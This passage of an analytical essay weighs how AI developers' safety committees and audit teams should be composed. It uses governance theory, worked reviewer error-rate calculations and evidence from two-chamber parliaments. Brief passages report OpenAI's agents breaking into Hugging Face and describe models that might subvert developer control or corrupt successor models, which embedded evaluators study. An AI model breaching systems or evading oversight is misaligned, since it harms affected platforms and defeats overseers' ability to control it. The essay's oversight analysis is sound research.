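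Outside members also need the cooperation of the company's staff. In April 2019, Google closed an eight-member advisory council on AI little more than a week after announcing it. Employees had protested against one of the members. Letting staff comment on candidates in advance might have prevented this, but it would also give them some influence over who reviews their work.

### An audit team that reports to the board

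Schuett's proposal for an internal audit team that reports to the board would give directors more information without changing the board's membership. Under the profession's standards, the board also approves the appointment and removal of the head of internal audit, which makes it harder for a chief executive to dismiss one who finds something embarrassing.

Schuett expects a developer to manage risks better if an audit team keeps checking how it does so. He also expects the board to get a more accurate view of those risks, and whistleblowers to have somewhere to report concerns. But he concedes that there isn't much empirical evidence for these benefits. An audit team costs money and slows work down, and its value depends on whether its members are able and willing to find weaknesses. He sees the team as one additional layer of defense.

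The accord's internal team is meant to check the controls, as an audit team would, and also to ensure that problems are fixed. The second task may be a weakness. Internal auditors usually leave repairs to others, because someone who has designed a repair is badly placed to judge whether it works. The accord has internal auditors report to the board committee, but it doesn't specify who hires or dismisses them.

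A December 2025 paper on designing internal audit for frontier AI developers compares in-house teams, outside firms and a mixture of the two. It also considers what the auditors should examine, how often, and how much sensitive information they need. Employees know the systems and where to look for evidence, but they may hope to move into one of the teams they audit. An outside firm has less to fear from individual managers, but takes longer to understand the company and creates another way for secrets to leak. A mixed team looks the most promising for a company whose models change every few months, since it includes both people who can find the right records and people who can report freely on them.

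### Protections borrowed from independent agencies

Nicholas Caputo proposes giving AI companies' safety teams some of the protections that have traditionally insulated independent US agencies from the president. Congress set up agencies such as the Federal Reserve partly because elected politicians may sacrifice long-term interests to short-term ones. Executives are similarly tempted when a safety test threatens a launch.

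The first protection is removal only for cause, which would let executives dismiss a safety team's leaders for misconduct or neglect, but not for reaching an unwelcome conclusion. The second is ratification by the board, which would give directors a say in executives' decisions about the team, much as the Senate confirms the heads of agencies. The third is separate funding, so that executives couldn't punish the team by cutting its staff or computing power. The Federal Reserve has a strong version of this protection because it funds itself from its own income and doesn't need Congress to approve its budget.

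Caputo's approach could make a management safety group more independent without replacing anyone in it. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, for example, could keep its members and their technical knowledge, but they would no longer need the chief executive's approval to serve another year. They would still share their colleagues' training and assumptions, so the protections would help more when members are afraid to report a hazard than when they fail to notice it.

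The dismissal of three OpenAI safety employees in 2026 suggests why a rule allowing removal only for cause wouldn't be enough. According to thezvi, the ostensible reason was that they had shared information inappropriately while working with outside safety researchers. That could count as cause if it was true and serious enough, so the rule would have helped them only if someone other than their managers decided whether it was. The board could make that judgment if it had to ratify dismissals and its directors heard from the employees as well as the executives who wanted to dismiss them.

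A safety team that executives can't easily dismiss may also be slow or wrong. Federal agencies answer to courts and Congress, while a company's safety team would answer mainly to its board. Directors would have to distinguish a cautious decision from a bad one, which takes some technical knowledge. Caputo's protections therefore give the board less reason to suspect the safety team's motives, but the board still needs expertise.

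### Independence without information

Suppose a new model could cause serious harm in ten ways. The company's tests look for seven of them, and staff send the results to a committee of independent directors. The directors might notice if staff misread one of the seven results. They would probably miss the other three dangers because the results don't cover them, and making the committee more independent wouldn't help.

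Such a committee is independent in name only, because its members can disagree with management but management decides what they know about. If staff found eight dangers and left one out of the report, even an AI researcher on the committee who asked why it covered only seven would need another source to learn about the eighth.

The committee may also get its information too late. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught the problems behind the incident, because they arose much earlier in development. A model that pursues aims its developers didn't intend could do damage inside the company before release, or try to corrupt its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures,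 such as whether its monitoring covers every place where staff use a model. Apollo evaluates models itself and would benefit from wider access, but its argument seems right. It applies equally to directors who read a report shortly before a release.

Access alone doesn't solve the problem either, because there can be too much material to review. After the Hugging Face incident, two staff members of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated at OpenAI. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they first had two days on site and eventually six. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which the investigators said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote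 that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. Part-time directors would have even more trouble reviewing that much material.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

One attempt to deal with this is to use embedded assessors, who work inside a developer for weeks or months but belong to another organization. In September 2026, after Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators the access its employees have, Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which all research AI safety.

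According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said it would give assessors some of the same resources as its own researchers, including versions of models saved during training, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with the staff responsible. OpenAI said this would help assessors "uncover failures we may not have anticipated", which is the purpose of complementary review. It also presented the program as part of its commitments under the accord.

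Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the largest announced team, with six people working within OpenAI for four months. They will study whether models try to subvert the company's control over them or their successors. First, they will examine whether training rewards such behavior and whether tests can provoke it. They will also look for it in OpenAI's own use of its models and examine whether anyone could detect it from the models' reasoning.

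The other three assignments are narrower. METR will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledges that METR had proposed a broader survey. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing how well OpenAI's own tests capture behavior such as deception and manipulation. Goodfire will analyze the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Thezvi comments that this looks a lot like contract work, though it could be useful.

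Apollo negotiated fairly detailed rules about what it can publish. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how these redactions affect its conclusions. It can publish something an employee told it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the findings. This is a sensible compromise because readers can at least learn that something is missing.

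The rules on talking to staff are more restrictive. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports that OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo can speak to. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee with bad news about her manager might reasonably decide not to approach them. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four organizations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She says interviews help evaluators find their blind spots.

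Tomek Korbak, one of the three dismissed employees, had been OpenAI's technical contact for outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face incident. He accused the company of quietly retreating from Altman's promise of "employee-like access". Mother Jones adds that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for security or intellectual property reasons, or when sharing it is technically infeasible, and that it set different terms for each organization. The magazine isn't neutral, since its parent organization has sued OpenAI, but its description of the staff restrictions matches other accounts.

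OpenAI replied that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and they have a process for getting company statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

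The critics seem right that the terms fall well short of employee-like access, even if the work turns out to be valuable. A right to ask for an interview is much weaker than a right to have one, and the company learns from each request whom the assessor wants to question. The reply still makes fair points. These are pilots, no law forced OpenAI to start them, and a developer has good reasons to protect its code and its employees' private conversations.

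Thezvi objects that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. A board committee has particular reason to want outsiders to check this, because managers would otherwise be reporting on themselves. Transluce may come closer to doing so in a second assessment planned for early 2027, which would include information on how test results influence release decisions. The assessors would be most useful to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee if its members could choose some of the questions and hear the answers without management present.

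## Models of when a second reviewer helps

At OpenAI, management decides whether a model is ready, but the Safety and Security Committee can still stop the release. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) covers a similar arrangement in its comparison of organizations whose members sometimes misjudge projects. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if both reviewers approve it, while in a polyarchy either reviewer can approve it alone. The hierarchy accepts fewer bad projects but also rejects more good ones.

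A safety committee with a veto turns a release decision into a hierarchy, so it should reduce missed hazards and increase false alarms. The size of each effect depends on how good the reviewers are and how often they make the same mistakes.

### A calculation with two reviewers

Suppose, for illustration, that management misses the danger in 20% of the unsafe models it reviews. The company adds a second reviewer, who would also miss 20% if she worked alone, and either management or the reviewer can stop a release.

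Call each reviewer's miss rate p, and the correlation between their errors r. If her errors have nothing to do with management's, r is 0. If the two always miss the same models, r is 1. The company releases an unsafe model only when both reviewers miss the danger, and the chance of that is:

p² + r·p(1 − p)

The first term is the chance that two unconnected reviewers both miss the danger. The second is the extra chance from their tendency to err together. If each reviewer misses 20% of unsafe models, the share that both miss is 4% when r is 0, 12% when r is 0.5, and 20% when r is 1, the same share as one reviewer alone.

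A reviewer with management's training and sources of information will probably share some of its errors, so we assume r = 0.5 for this insider. An outsider who knows less might miss 40% of unsafe models, but with errors unrelated to management's. Management and the outsider would then both miss 20% of 40%, or 8%, of unsafe models. That is fewer than management and the insider would both miss, even though the outsider alone misses twice as many as the insider. The outsider keeps this advantage until her own miss rate passes 60%.

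A reviewer would help more than one whose errors are unrelated to management's if she were especially good at the problems management is bad at, which would make r negative. If she missed 20% of unsafe models but never the ones management missed, nothing unsafe would get through. A company might get closer to this by choosing a specialist in a danger its own staff understand poorly, such as the spread of pathogens.

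### The price in false alarms

Now suppose each reviewer also objects to 10% of safe models. Since either can stop a release, the company blocks 19% of safe models when r is 0, 14.5% when r is 0.5, and 10% when r is 1. Under this rule, when the reviewers disagree with each other more often, they catch more hazards but also cause more delay.

Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how common unsafe models are. If one model in ten is unsafe, replacing the reviewer at r = 0.5 with an equally skilled one at r = 0 stops eight more unsafe models in every thousand and blocks about 40 more safe ones. The company should accept this if missing an unsafe model is more than about five times as bad as blocking a safe one. If only one model in a hundred is unsafe, missing it has to be about 56 times as bad. That condition seems easy to meet when the model could help someone make a biological weapon,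 and much harder when it sometimes gives poor medical advice.

The outsider who misses 40% of unsafe models may also raise more false alarms, because people who don't understand a result can err in either direction. If she objects to 20% of safe models, the company blocks 28% of them. Compared with the insider at r = 0.5, she still reduces missed hazards from 12% to 8% but nearly doubles false alarms. If one model in ten is unsafe, the company blocks about 30 more safe models for each additional hazard it stops. A lack of expertise may therefore do more harm through needless delays than through missed hazards.

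A committee can reduce both kinds of error if its members judge independently. In *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (1988), Sah and Stiglitz studied how large a committee should be and how many members should have to agree, given the cost of each extra evaluation. Suppose that three reviewers decide on each model by majority vote, and each has the original error rates of 20% and 10%. If all errors are unrelated, management and the committee together miss about 2% of unsafe models and block 12.5% of safe ones. Both figures are lower than with a single uncorrelated reviewer, because one member's mistake can't decide the committee's vote alone.

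| Second reviewer | Unsafe models released | Safe models blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 10% |
| Equal skill, r = 1 | 20% | 10% |
| Equal skill, r = 0.5 | 12% | 14.5% |
| Equal skill, r = 0 | 4% | 19% |
| Misses 40%, r = 0 | 8% | 19% |
| Misses 40%, false alarms 20%, r = 0 | 8% | 28% |
| Committee of three, majority vote, all errors unrelated | 2.1% | 12.5% |

Three reviewers chosen by one executive are likely to make related errors. If he picks people who think as he does, the committee starts to behave like a single reviewer. Its quality also depends on how well he judges people. In *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems* (1986), Sah and Stiglitz found that the quality of managers varies more over time when the power to appoint them is centralized. By the same reasoning, a management safety group might go from excellent to poor when a chief executive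 with good judgment is succeeded by one without it. Having someone else appoint the reviewers makes it less likely that they and management are bad at the same time.

### Two readers of one report

The calculation assumes that both reviewers see the relevant facts, that they report what they think, and that management works just as hard once someone else is checking. The first assumption is probably the least realistic, because board committees see mostly what the company's staff have found.

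Suppose management misses 20% of unsafe models, half because the tests never looked for the danger and half because management misread the results. An outside director with no ties to the company reads the same results, and her misreadings are independent of management's. Both miss the 10% of unsafe models whose danger doesn't appear in the results. Each misreads one in nine of the other 90%, so they both misread about 1% of all unsafe models. Adding her review therefore reduces the share of unsafe models missed from 20% to about 11%.

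This is almost the same as the 12% for the insider at r = 0.5, even though the director would pass any test of independence. Her errors match management's because both have read the same report. Adding more directors who also read it can't reduce the figure below 10%.

### Why managers might tell an independent board less

The missing tests in this example were an honest mistake. Managers can also choose what to tell a reviewer, and the reviewer's independence may affect that choice. Adams and Ferreira (2007), in *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, analyzed a chief executive who needs his board's advice but doesn't want it to overrule him.

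In their model, stockholders first decide how independent the board should be. The company then must choose a project. The chief executive learns something useful about the options, and there is some chance that the directors can learn it only from him. He decides whether to tell them. The directors then gather their own information and decide how closely to monitor him. If their monitoring succeeds, they choose the project. If it fails, he chooses, and they can only advise him.

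A CEO who tells the board more gets better advice, but the directors also become more likely to impose a project he dislikes. A more independent board monitors him more intensively, which increases that risk. Adams and Ferreira show that he stops sharing information once the board is too independent. Stockholders may then do better with a friendlier board, which would intervene less but learn more from him.

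Adams and Ferreira argue that a board may not get the information by demanding it and punishing the CEO for withholding it, because directors spend little time at the company and may not know what information they need. Similarly, a safety committee can't ask about a test it has never heard of.

In another invented example, managers learn of 100 serious hazards over several years. A friendly board hears about 80 of them and acts on 60% of those, so it stops 48. A tough board acts on 95% of the hazards it hears about, but it hears about only 40, so it stops 38. The friendly board is safer even though it is more lenient. But if the tough board had a source that told it about 60 hazards, it would stop 57. The tough board needs to hear about just over half of the hazards to stop more than the friendly one.

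This theory doesn't fit a safety committee perfectly. In the theory, executives share information because they want advice, and a committee that mostly approves or blocks releases may have little advice to offer. Executives would then have less reason to be open with it, however friendly it was. But a committee whose approval the company needs can refuse to decide until it has seen more, which helps when it can tell that something is missing. OpenAI's committee seems to have used this power, since Kolter testified that its requests for data had delayed releases.

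Adams and Ferreira also consider splitting the two roles. In several European countries, companies have a management board and a separate supervisory board. A chief executive can speak freely to his advisers if they aren't the people who might overrule him. Making the supervisory board more independent then doesn't have the same drawback. They suggest that committees could separate the roles within a single board, and they compare an audit committee with a supervisory board.

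An AI developer could do something similar, with one body to advise researchers on risks and another to approve releases. But executives would speak freely to the advisers only if they expected the advisers to keep what they heard from the approvers. The company would get good advice, but the approving committee could remain ignorant of a hazard the advisers knew about unless it found out for itself. This would suit stockholders who want sound strategy better than anyone who wants the committee to catch hazards in products that management would rather release.

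### When insiders should decide

Suppose an independent committee has power over a release, but the company's researchers know far more than it does. The committee can decide for itself or defer to them. Harris and Raviv (*A Theory of Board Control and Size*, 2008) worked out when each is better for a company's owners.

In their model, the board chooses the scale of some activity. The best scale depends partly on what insiders know and partly on what outsiders can learn. Insiders want a larger scale than the one that maximizes profits, and the loss from a wrong choice grows with the square of the error. For an AI company, the scale could be how widely it releases a model.

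Ignoring for now what outsiders know, suppose the insiders' information could put the best scale anywhere on a range of 12 points. The insiders always want one point more than is best. If outsiders let them decide, the loss is 1. If outsiders decide for themselves, they have to rely on what insiders tell them, and because insiders have a reason to exaggerate, outsiders can't believe a precise number. Insiders can credibly convey only whether the best scale is below or above 4. Outsiders then choose the middle of the remaining range, with an average loss of 4, so deferring to the insiders is clearly better.

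If the insiders want three points more than is best, they can't credibly tell the outsiders anything. The outsiders should still defer, because they lose 9 by deferring and 12 on average by deciding alone. If the insiders want four points more than is best, the loss from deferring rises to 16, and the outsiders should decide for themselves even though they are guessing. A conflict of interest therefore has to be fairly large before uninformed outsiders should overrule knowledgeable insiders.

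This doesn't explain why insiders should control the board, because outsiders in control could defer to insiders whenever that was best. Harris and Raviv argue that outsiders in control keep the decision for themselves more often than they should, and that they have less reason to study the company because they can decide without doing so. When insiders are in control, they never hand a decision to outsiders who haven't studied the company, so an outsider who wants influence has to study it first.

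In their model, insiders should control the board only under demanding conditions. One is that their information is critical, meaning that it outweighs the conflict of interest and is more than six times as important as the outsiders' information. When neither side's information is critical, outsiders should control the board if the conflict of interest outweighs the importance of at least one side's information. Outsiders should also have control if the two sides' information is about equally important, provided it isn't too costly for them to inform themselves. If the conflict is very small, whoever has the more important information should have control.

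Harris and Raviv expect high-technology startups to have insider-controlled boards with few outsiders. An AI developer seems to fit this description because its researchers know things about an unreleased model that hardly anyone else could learn quickly. But in their theory, success means profit, and the outsiders represent the owners and are paid in shares. If a release would be profitable for the company and dangerous for everyone else, those outsiders would share much of management's bias. The theory supports outside control of safety decisions only if the outsiders care about safety for some reason other than the share price. OpenAI tries to ensure this by giving its committee members a duty to disregard stockholders' interests, and Anthropic gives its trustees no shares.

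The number of outsiders also matters. In the model, one outsider who learns the relevant facts can share them with the rest, so each member is tempted to leave the work to someone else, especially in a larger group. A safety committee of ten could therefore have fewer members who have read the technical appendix than a committee of three.

Uninformed outsiders can still be useful on a board if they refuse by default. Harris and Raviv describe a study by Gillette and colleagues (2003) of boards on which informed insiders wanted to accept every project and uninformed outsiders had a veto. The average project was bad, so outsiders had reason to veto anything they weren't sure about. In theory, the outsiders might have vetoed everything, or the board might have approved only the good projects. In experiments, the second outcome occurred in the vast majority of cases. Harris and Raviv suspect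 that if the average project were good, outsiders would approve everything, making their veto useless.

If most models that reach a safety committee are safe, a poorly informed committee may drift into approving every model. One remedy is to presume that any model close to a dangerous threshold is unsafe until staff show otherwise. Management would then have to produce evidence of safety to get approval, and the committee wouldn't have to discover the danger itself. This presumption would also increase false alarms, so it makes more sense for a few very capable models than for every minor update.

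### Giving reviewers opposite incentives

Friendly boards do well in Adams and Ferreira's theory because the chief executive holds information that the directors can't easily get elsewhere. The argument changes if someone else can look for that information. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, asked whether an organization should hire one neutral investigator or two people who argue for opposite sides.

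Their argument starts from the difficulty of checking how hard someone has searched. An organization may only be able to reward people according to its final decision. Suppose a developer plans a limited release and asks one tester to look both for reasons to cancel it and for reasons to release the model more widely. If the company rewards her for changing the plan, she does well when she finds a serious hazard. But if she keeps looking and finds an equally strong reason for a wider release, the two findings may cancel out. The company would then keep its original plan and she would look as if she had found nothing, so she has a reason to stop after one discovery.

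Rewarding a single reviewer when the plan stays the same doesn't work well either, because she could then collect the reward without searching. The problem is much smaller with two advocates, one who gains if the company cancels the release and one who gains if it releases the model widely. Neither loses by finding strong evidence for her own side, and each has a reason to look for evidence the other would prefer to leave out.

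An AI developer's product team argues for release because it gains from launching its product, but the developer may have nobody who gains from showing that the launch is dangerous. The company could correct this by assigning some testers to build the strongest case against each major release and judging them on the hazards they prove. These testers could be employees with the same training as the product team but different incentives.

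Advocates can also conceal evidence that hurts their case. A tester whose career depends on finding hazards may omit a result showing that a safeguard works, so an opponent has to be able to find it. Someone also has to be able to judge between the advocates. If a committee understands neither of them, hearing both could leave it worse off than hearing one candid expert, particularly if the more confident speaker tends to win. Advocacy works better for evidence that people can check, such as a successful attack on a safeguard, than for forecasts of what a model might do in a year.

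### Backups that fail together

The political scientist Martin Landau made a similar argument for backups in a 1969 essay on duplication and overlap in public administration. He argued that a system can be more reliable than any of its parts, as long as the parts fail independently. He was responding to reformers, who tended to regard overlapping agencies as waste. In the earlier example, three reviewers who each miss 20% of unsafe models would together miss less than 1%, if their errors were unrelated and any of them could stop a release. Models of two-chamber legislatures rest on much the same idea.

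Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that adding people can make a system less safe. After the September 11, 2001 attacks, the United States rushed more guards to its nuclear facilities, and experts told Congress to add still more. Sagan argued, for three reasons, that more guards could make the facilities less secure.

A single cause can make several backups fail at once, which engineers call a common-mode failure. An extra guard can even be that cause if he is working with the attackers. An AI developer takes a similar risk when it gives more reviewers access to a model that others want to steal. More often, though, the common cause is probably a bad test that every reviewer trusts.

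People may also work less carefully when they think someone else will catch their mistakes. Suppose management and a second reviewer both relax. If their errors are unrelated, together they still do better than one careful reviewer who misses 20%, as long as each misses less than about 45%. If the correlation between their errors, r, is 0.5, that limit falls to about 31%. At that correlation, if each misses 40%, they jointly miss 28%, and the company would have been safer with management working carefully alone. Mirrored reviewers therefore have less room for carelessness before the second review does more harm than good.

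Sagan's last reason is that people who feel protected take more risks. A developer with a respected safety committee might train more dangerous models, or set a tighter schedule, because it expects the committee to catch any serious problem. Suppose 20% of unsafe models get through one review and 12% get through two. If the company responds to the second review by taking more risks, and the share of its models that are unsafe rises from one in ten to one in six, it releases as many unsafe models as before.

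Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system as it gained more guards. The results supported two of Sagan's three reasons, including common-mode failure. Such a simulation can test whether an argument is internally consistent, but it can't measure how strong the effect is at a real company. Sagan's account of shared causes also largely fits Landau's theory, because Landau's case depended on failures being independent. Sagan and Landau disagree mostly about whether an organization can keep its backups independent once they work in the same building and know about each other.

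### Conditions that favor each composition

Mirrored composition works better when the main difficulty is understanding the evidence, insiders hold nearly all of it, and their interests are close to those of the people the review is meant to protect. A subtle flaw in a training method might fit, because the researchers have no reason to want it and an outsider might not recognize it even after reading the code. Mirrored composition also looks better when false alarms do a lot of harm and serious hazards are rare.

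A board whose members differ from management works better when management has strong reasons to approve, when its staff share a blind spot, or when a missed hazard would be far worse than a delay. A release that would beat a competitor by a week could meet all three conditions. But the reviewers need enough skill to limit their own errors and information that management can't withhold.

A company can change some of these conditions. If it gives a committee its own testers and a right to see raw results, managers can hide less and the committee no longer depends on their goodwill, so it loses less information by being independent. Under Adams and Ferreira's theory, making a committee more independent without such access could reduce what it learns. Researchers have tested this prediction on company boards by comparing firms that outsiders find easy or hard to understand, although Adams, Hermalin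 and Weisbach caution that a board's membership and its actions are jointly determined.

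## Evidence from second chambers of parliament

In 2000, 37% of the world's 178 parliaments had two chambers, according to *Bicameral Parliamentary Systems*. A bill usually starts in one chamber and then goes to the other for review, much as a model goes to a safety committee after management has decided to release it. Second chambers vary in how closely they resemble the first. In 1999, Britain changed the membership of its second chamber but not the chamber's powers, while OpenAI changed both when it replaced its safety committee in 2024. The British case is therefore better evidence of the effect of membership alone.

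### Congruence and symmetry

In *Patterns of Democracy* (2012), Arend Lijphart classifies two-chamber parliaments by congruence, which is how closely the chambers resemble each other in political make-up, and symmetry, which is how close they are to having equal powers. Second chambers' powers vary widely. Meg Russell notes in *A Stronger Second Chamber?* (2010) that Spain's can delay a bill for two months, while Australia's can block it completely.

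Lijphart's congruence corresponds to a safety body's composition, and his symmetry corresponds to its power. The match is imperfect because Lijphart focuses mostly on whom members represent, while members of a safety body can also differ from management in training, pay and sources of information.

| Make-up | Powers | Parliament | Similar safety body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different | Equal | Australia | Outsiders who can stop a release |
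| Similar | Equal | Italy | Employees who can stop a release |
| Different | Unequal | Spain | Outsiders who only advise |
| Similar | Unequal | Austria | Employees who only advise |

Lijphart scores parliaments on how strongly they divide power between two chambers. A parliament gets four points if its chambers have different make-ups and roughly equal powers. It loses one point if the chambers are similar and another if their powers are unequal. A parliament with a single chamber gets one point. On this scale, a safety board of outsiders who can only advise would score three, the same as a board of employees with a veto. This may be about right, since management can ignore the outsiders and the employees may not dare to use their veto.

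### Why different chambers make change harder

James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962) that a second chamber matters most when it represents voters on a different basis from the first. Brunell and Feld (2012), in *Towards a theory of bicameralism*, consider this part of the book neglected.

A second chamber that represents voters on a different basis can make it harder for a small group to pass a bill, even if its members are no wiser than those of the first. Suppose nine voters live in a square of three rows and three columns. Each row elects one member of the first chamber, who votes as most of her row wants, and two members can pass a bill. Four voters are therefore enough to pass one, if two of them live in one row and two in another. All 27 such groups can still pass a bill if the second chamber also represents rows, but only nine can if it represents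 columns, because the group then needs a majority in two columns as well as in two rows.

William Riker and Saul Levmore, writing in 1992, were more concerned with unstable majorities. One majority may prefer option A to B, another B to C, and a third C to A. Whoever decides the order of the votes can then choose the winner. Levmore argued that a second chamber limits this power. Riker argued that two chambers tend to delay decisions when majorities are unstable, but can still pass a proposal that a clear majority prefers to every alternative. A rule requiring two-thirds of a single chamber would often block even that proposal.

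Management has a similar power over a safety committee if it decides which options the committee considers. A committee that must choose between releasing a model in March and canceling it will probably approve the release, even if most members would prefer to release it in June with fewer features. OpenAI's committee can require changes as well as halt a release, so management can't limit its choices as easily.

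In the models in George Tsebelis and Jeannette Money's *Bicameralism* (1997), each chamber has a preferred policy, and more existing laws survive the further apart those policies are. If one chamber wants a law with a strictness of 4 out of 10 and the other wants 6, they won't agree to change an existing law between 4 and 6, because any change would be worse for one of them. If both wanted 5, they would agree to change any law that wasn't already at 5.

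Before a release, the status quo is that nobody outside the company has the model, so a committee that wants something different from management makes release harder. The earlier calculation with two reviewers had a similar result, but there the reviewers disagreed because one had made a mistake. In these theories, members can understand the evidence perfectly and still disagree because they have different aims. A member might block a safe model because she opposes the whole industry, so it matters how her aims differ from management's, as well as how much.

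After a release, the same arrangement can work against safety. If both management and the committee must agree before the company withdraws a model, their differences will tend to keep it on the market. To avoid this, a company could require both to approve a release but let either order a withdrawal.

### What a like-minded chamber can add

The philosopher Jeremy Bentham thought a second chamber representing the same people as the first was useless at best. James Wilson, a framer of the US Constitution, disagreed. Law & Liberty's *Blind Tradition?* summarizes his view as "two heads are better than one", meaning that two chambers with the same voters can sometimes combine information better than a single chamber.

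*An Informational Rationale for Congruent Bicameralism* (Rogers 2001) calls two chambers congruent if their members come from similar sources and generally want the same things. Such chambers rarely block each other over goals, but one may know something the other doesn't. For example, both might want a safer drug law, while one has heard from hospitals and the other from manufacturers. Neither has much reason to mislead the other about what it has heard.

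This is the best parliamentary argument for mirrored composition. It suggests that a safety group of employees with the same aims and training as management could still catch errors if it had its own testers or contacts among outside scientists. But the argument holds only if the group learns something new, and it won't if it only reads the same report as management.

An extra review can also encourage the carelessness that Sagan warned about. Law & Liberty's *Too Many Steps of Review?* argues that American judges came to defer to legislatures on ordinary economic laws partly to avoid encouraging it. A safety committee might similarly return a careless report to the staff who wrote it, so that they don't rely on the committee to finish it.

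The order of review may matter too. *Bicameral Sequence* (Rogers 1998) treats the order in which chambers vote as a strategic choice, because information takes resources to gather and one chamber can use the other's expertise. At an AI developer, it seems natural for engineers to review first and directors second. This saves the directors time, but it also means they start with the engineers' view of which dangers are worth discussing. The directors could reduce this influence by listing their own questions before they read the engineers' report.

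### Spending and deficits

Most statistical research on second chambers measures public spending or borrowing, which are easier to count than bad laws. William Heller concluded in 1997 that two chambers lead to higher budget deficits than one, other things being equal. His explanation, quoted in Good Authority's *Downsizing Legislatures* (2010), is that each chamber can block the budget, so they have to make deals, and it is easier to agree on raising spending than on raising taxes.

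A safety committee and management could make similar deals. The committee might approve a doubtful release in return for more safety staff. Counting the releases the committee stopped wouldn't show whether this was a good deal or a terrible one.

Heller later found that the effect depends on the political system. When different parties control the two chambers of the US Congress, they trade favors and deficits rise. In *Political Denials* (2001), Heller argues that divided control has the opposite effect in parliamentary systems, where party discipline is stronger and a party that cooperates with its opponents makes it harder for voters to tell the parties apart. This suggests that the result of a disagreement depends partly on what each side gains by compromising.

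Bradbury and Crain's *Bicameral Legislatures and Fiscal Policy* (2002) comes closest to testing composition itself. They compared American states by how similar the voters represented by each state's two chambers were, using detailed data as a proxy for what voters wanted. States whose chambers represented less similar voters tended to spend less on several parts of the budget. This fits Buchanan and Tullock's theory, because a spending plan has to satisfy more kinds of voters when the chambers differ.

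What economists call the law of 1/n predicts that legislatures with more districts will spend more wastefully, because each member wants projects for her own district but taxpayers everywhere share the cost. If a bridge costs $100 million, each district pays $10 million when there are ten equal districts and $1 million when there are a hundred. *Legislative organization and government spending* (Bradbury and Crain, 2001) tested this prediction across countries with one and two chambers. *Law of k/n* (Chen and Malhotra, 2007) reviewed that study along with others and found that the law holds consistently in legislatures with one chamber but not in those with two. It suggests that the interaction between the chambers may explain the difference.

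Other studies find small effects or none. *Legislature Size, Bicameralism and Government Spending* (Ricciuti 2004) compared 75 countries from 1990 to 1998 and found that neither the size of the legislature nor a second chamber had a significant effect on total government spending or welfare spending. A more recent study, summarized in Poliscidata's *When Upper Chambers Diverge*, found that how similar the chambers' party makeup was affected spending where the chambers had similar powers, but hardly at all where one was much weaker. If the same is true of companies, changing who sits on a purely advisory body won't achieve much.

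Comparisons between countries are weak evidence because large and federal countries are more likely to have two chambers and may spend differently for other reasons. Nebraska allows a better comparison because it replaced its two chambers with one in 1937. Its spending per person fell sharply right afterwards compared with a weighted average of other states' spending that had previously followed a similar path. If the change had no effect, there would be about a 2% chance of seeing a difference this large. But the gap seems to have shrunk later, and one state in the 1930s is limited evidence.

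Together, these studies give some evidence that a second body with different membership stops more proposals, but they don't show that it stops the right ones. Lower spending could mean that a state avoided a useless bridge or failed to build a hospital it needed.

### The House of Lords before and after 1999

Britain's second chamber, the House of Lords, reviews bills from the elected House of Commons. Until 1999, most of its members were hereditary peers, who inherited their seats. Of the 640 hereditary peers who had registered to attend, 301 sat as Conservatives and only 19 as Labour. Tony Blair's Labour government removed 667 hereditary peers in all and let 92 stay. After that, the chamber consisted mostly of life peers, whom successive prime ministers had appointed. No party had a majority.

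The reform did not change the Lords' formal powers. The chamber could still delay most bills for about a year and financial bills for a month. It also kept an absolute veto over bills that started in the Lords and over secondary legislation, the detailed rules that ministers make under existing laws.

Many people expected the reform to weaken the chamber. Conservatives warned that the chamber would become "a pliant, supplicant body". The political scientist Matthew Flinders concluded that Britain's score on Lijphart's scale had fallen from 2.5 to 1.75, partly because the two chambers had become more alike.

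Russell argues that the opposite happened. The table combines her figures up to 2007 with averages calculated from session totals in UK Parliament's *Government defeats in the House of Lords* (2024). A defeat is a vote that the government loses, usually on an amendment to a bill.

| Period | Government | Defeats a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1974–79 | Labour | 75 |
| 1979–97 | Conservative | 13 |
| 1997–99 | Labour | 27 |
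| 1999–2001 (after the reform) | Labour | 24 |
| 2001–05 | Labour | 63 |
| 2005–07 | Labour | 43 |
| 2007–10 | Labour | 28 |
| 2010–15 | Conservative and Liberal Democrat | 20 |
| 2015–24 | Conservative | 64 |

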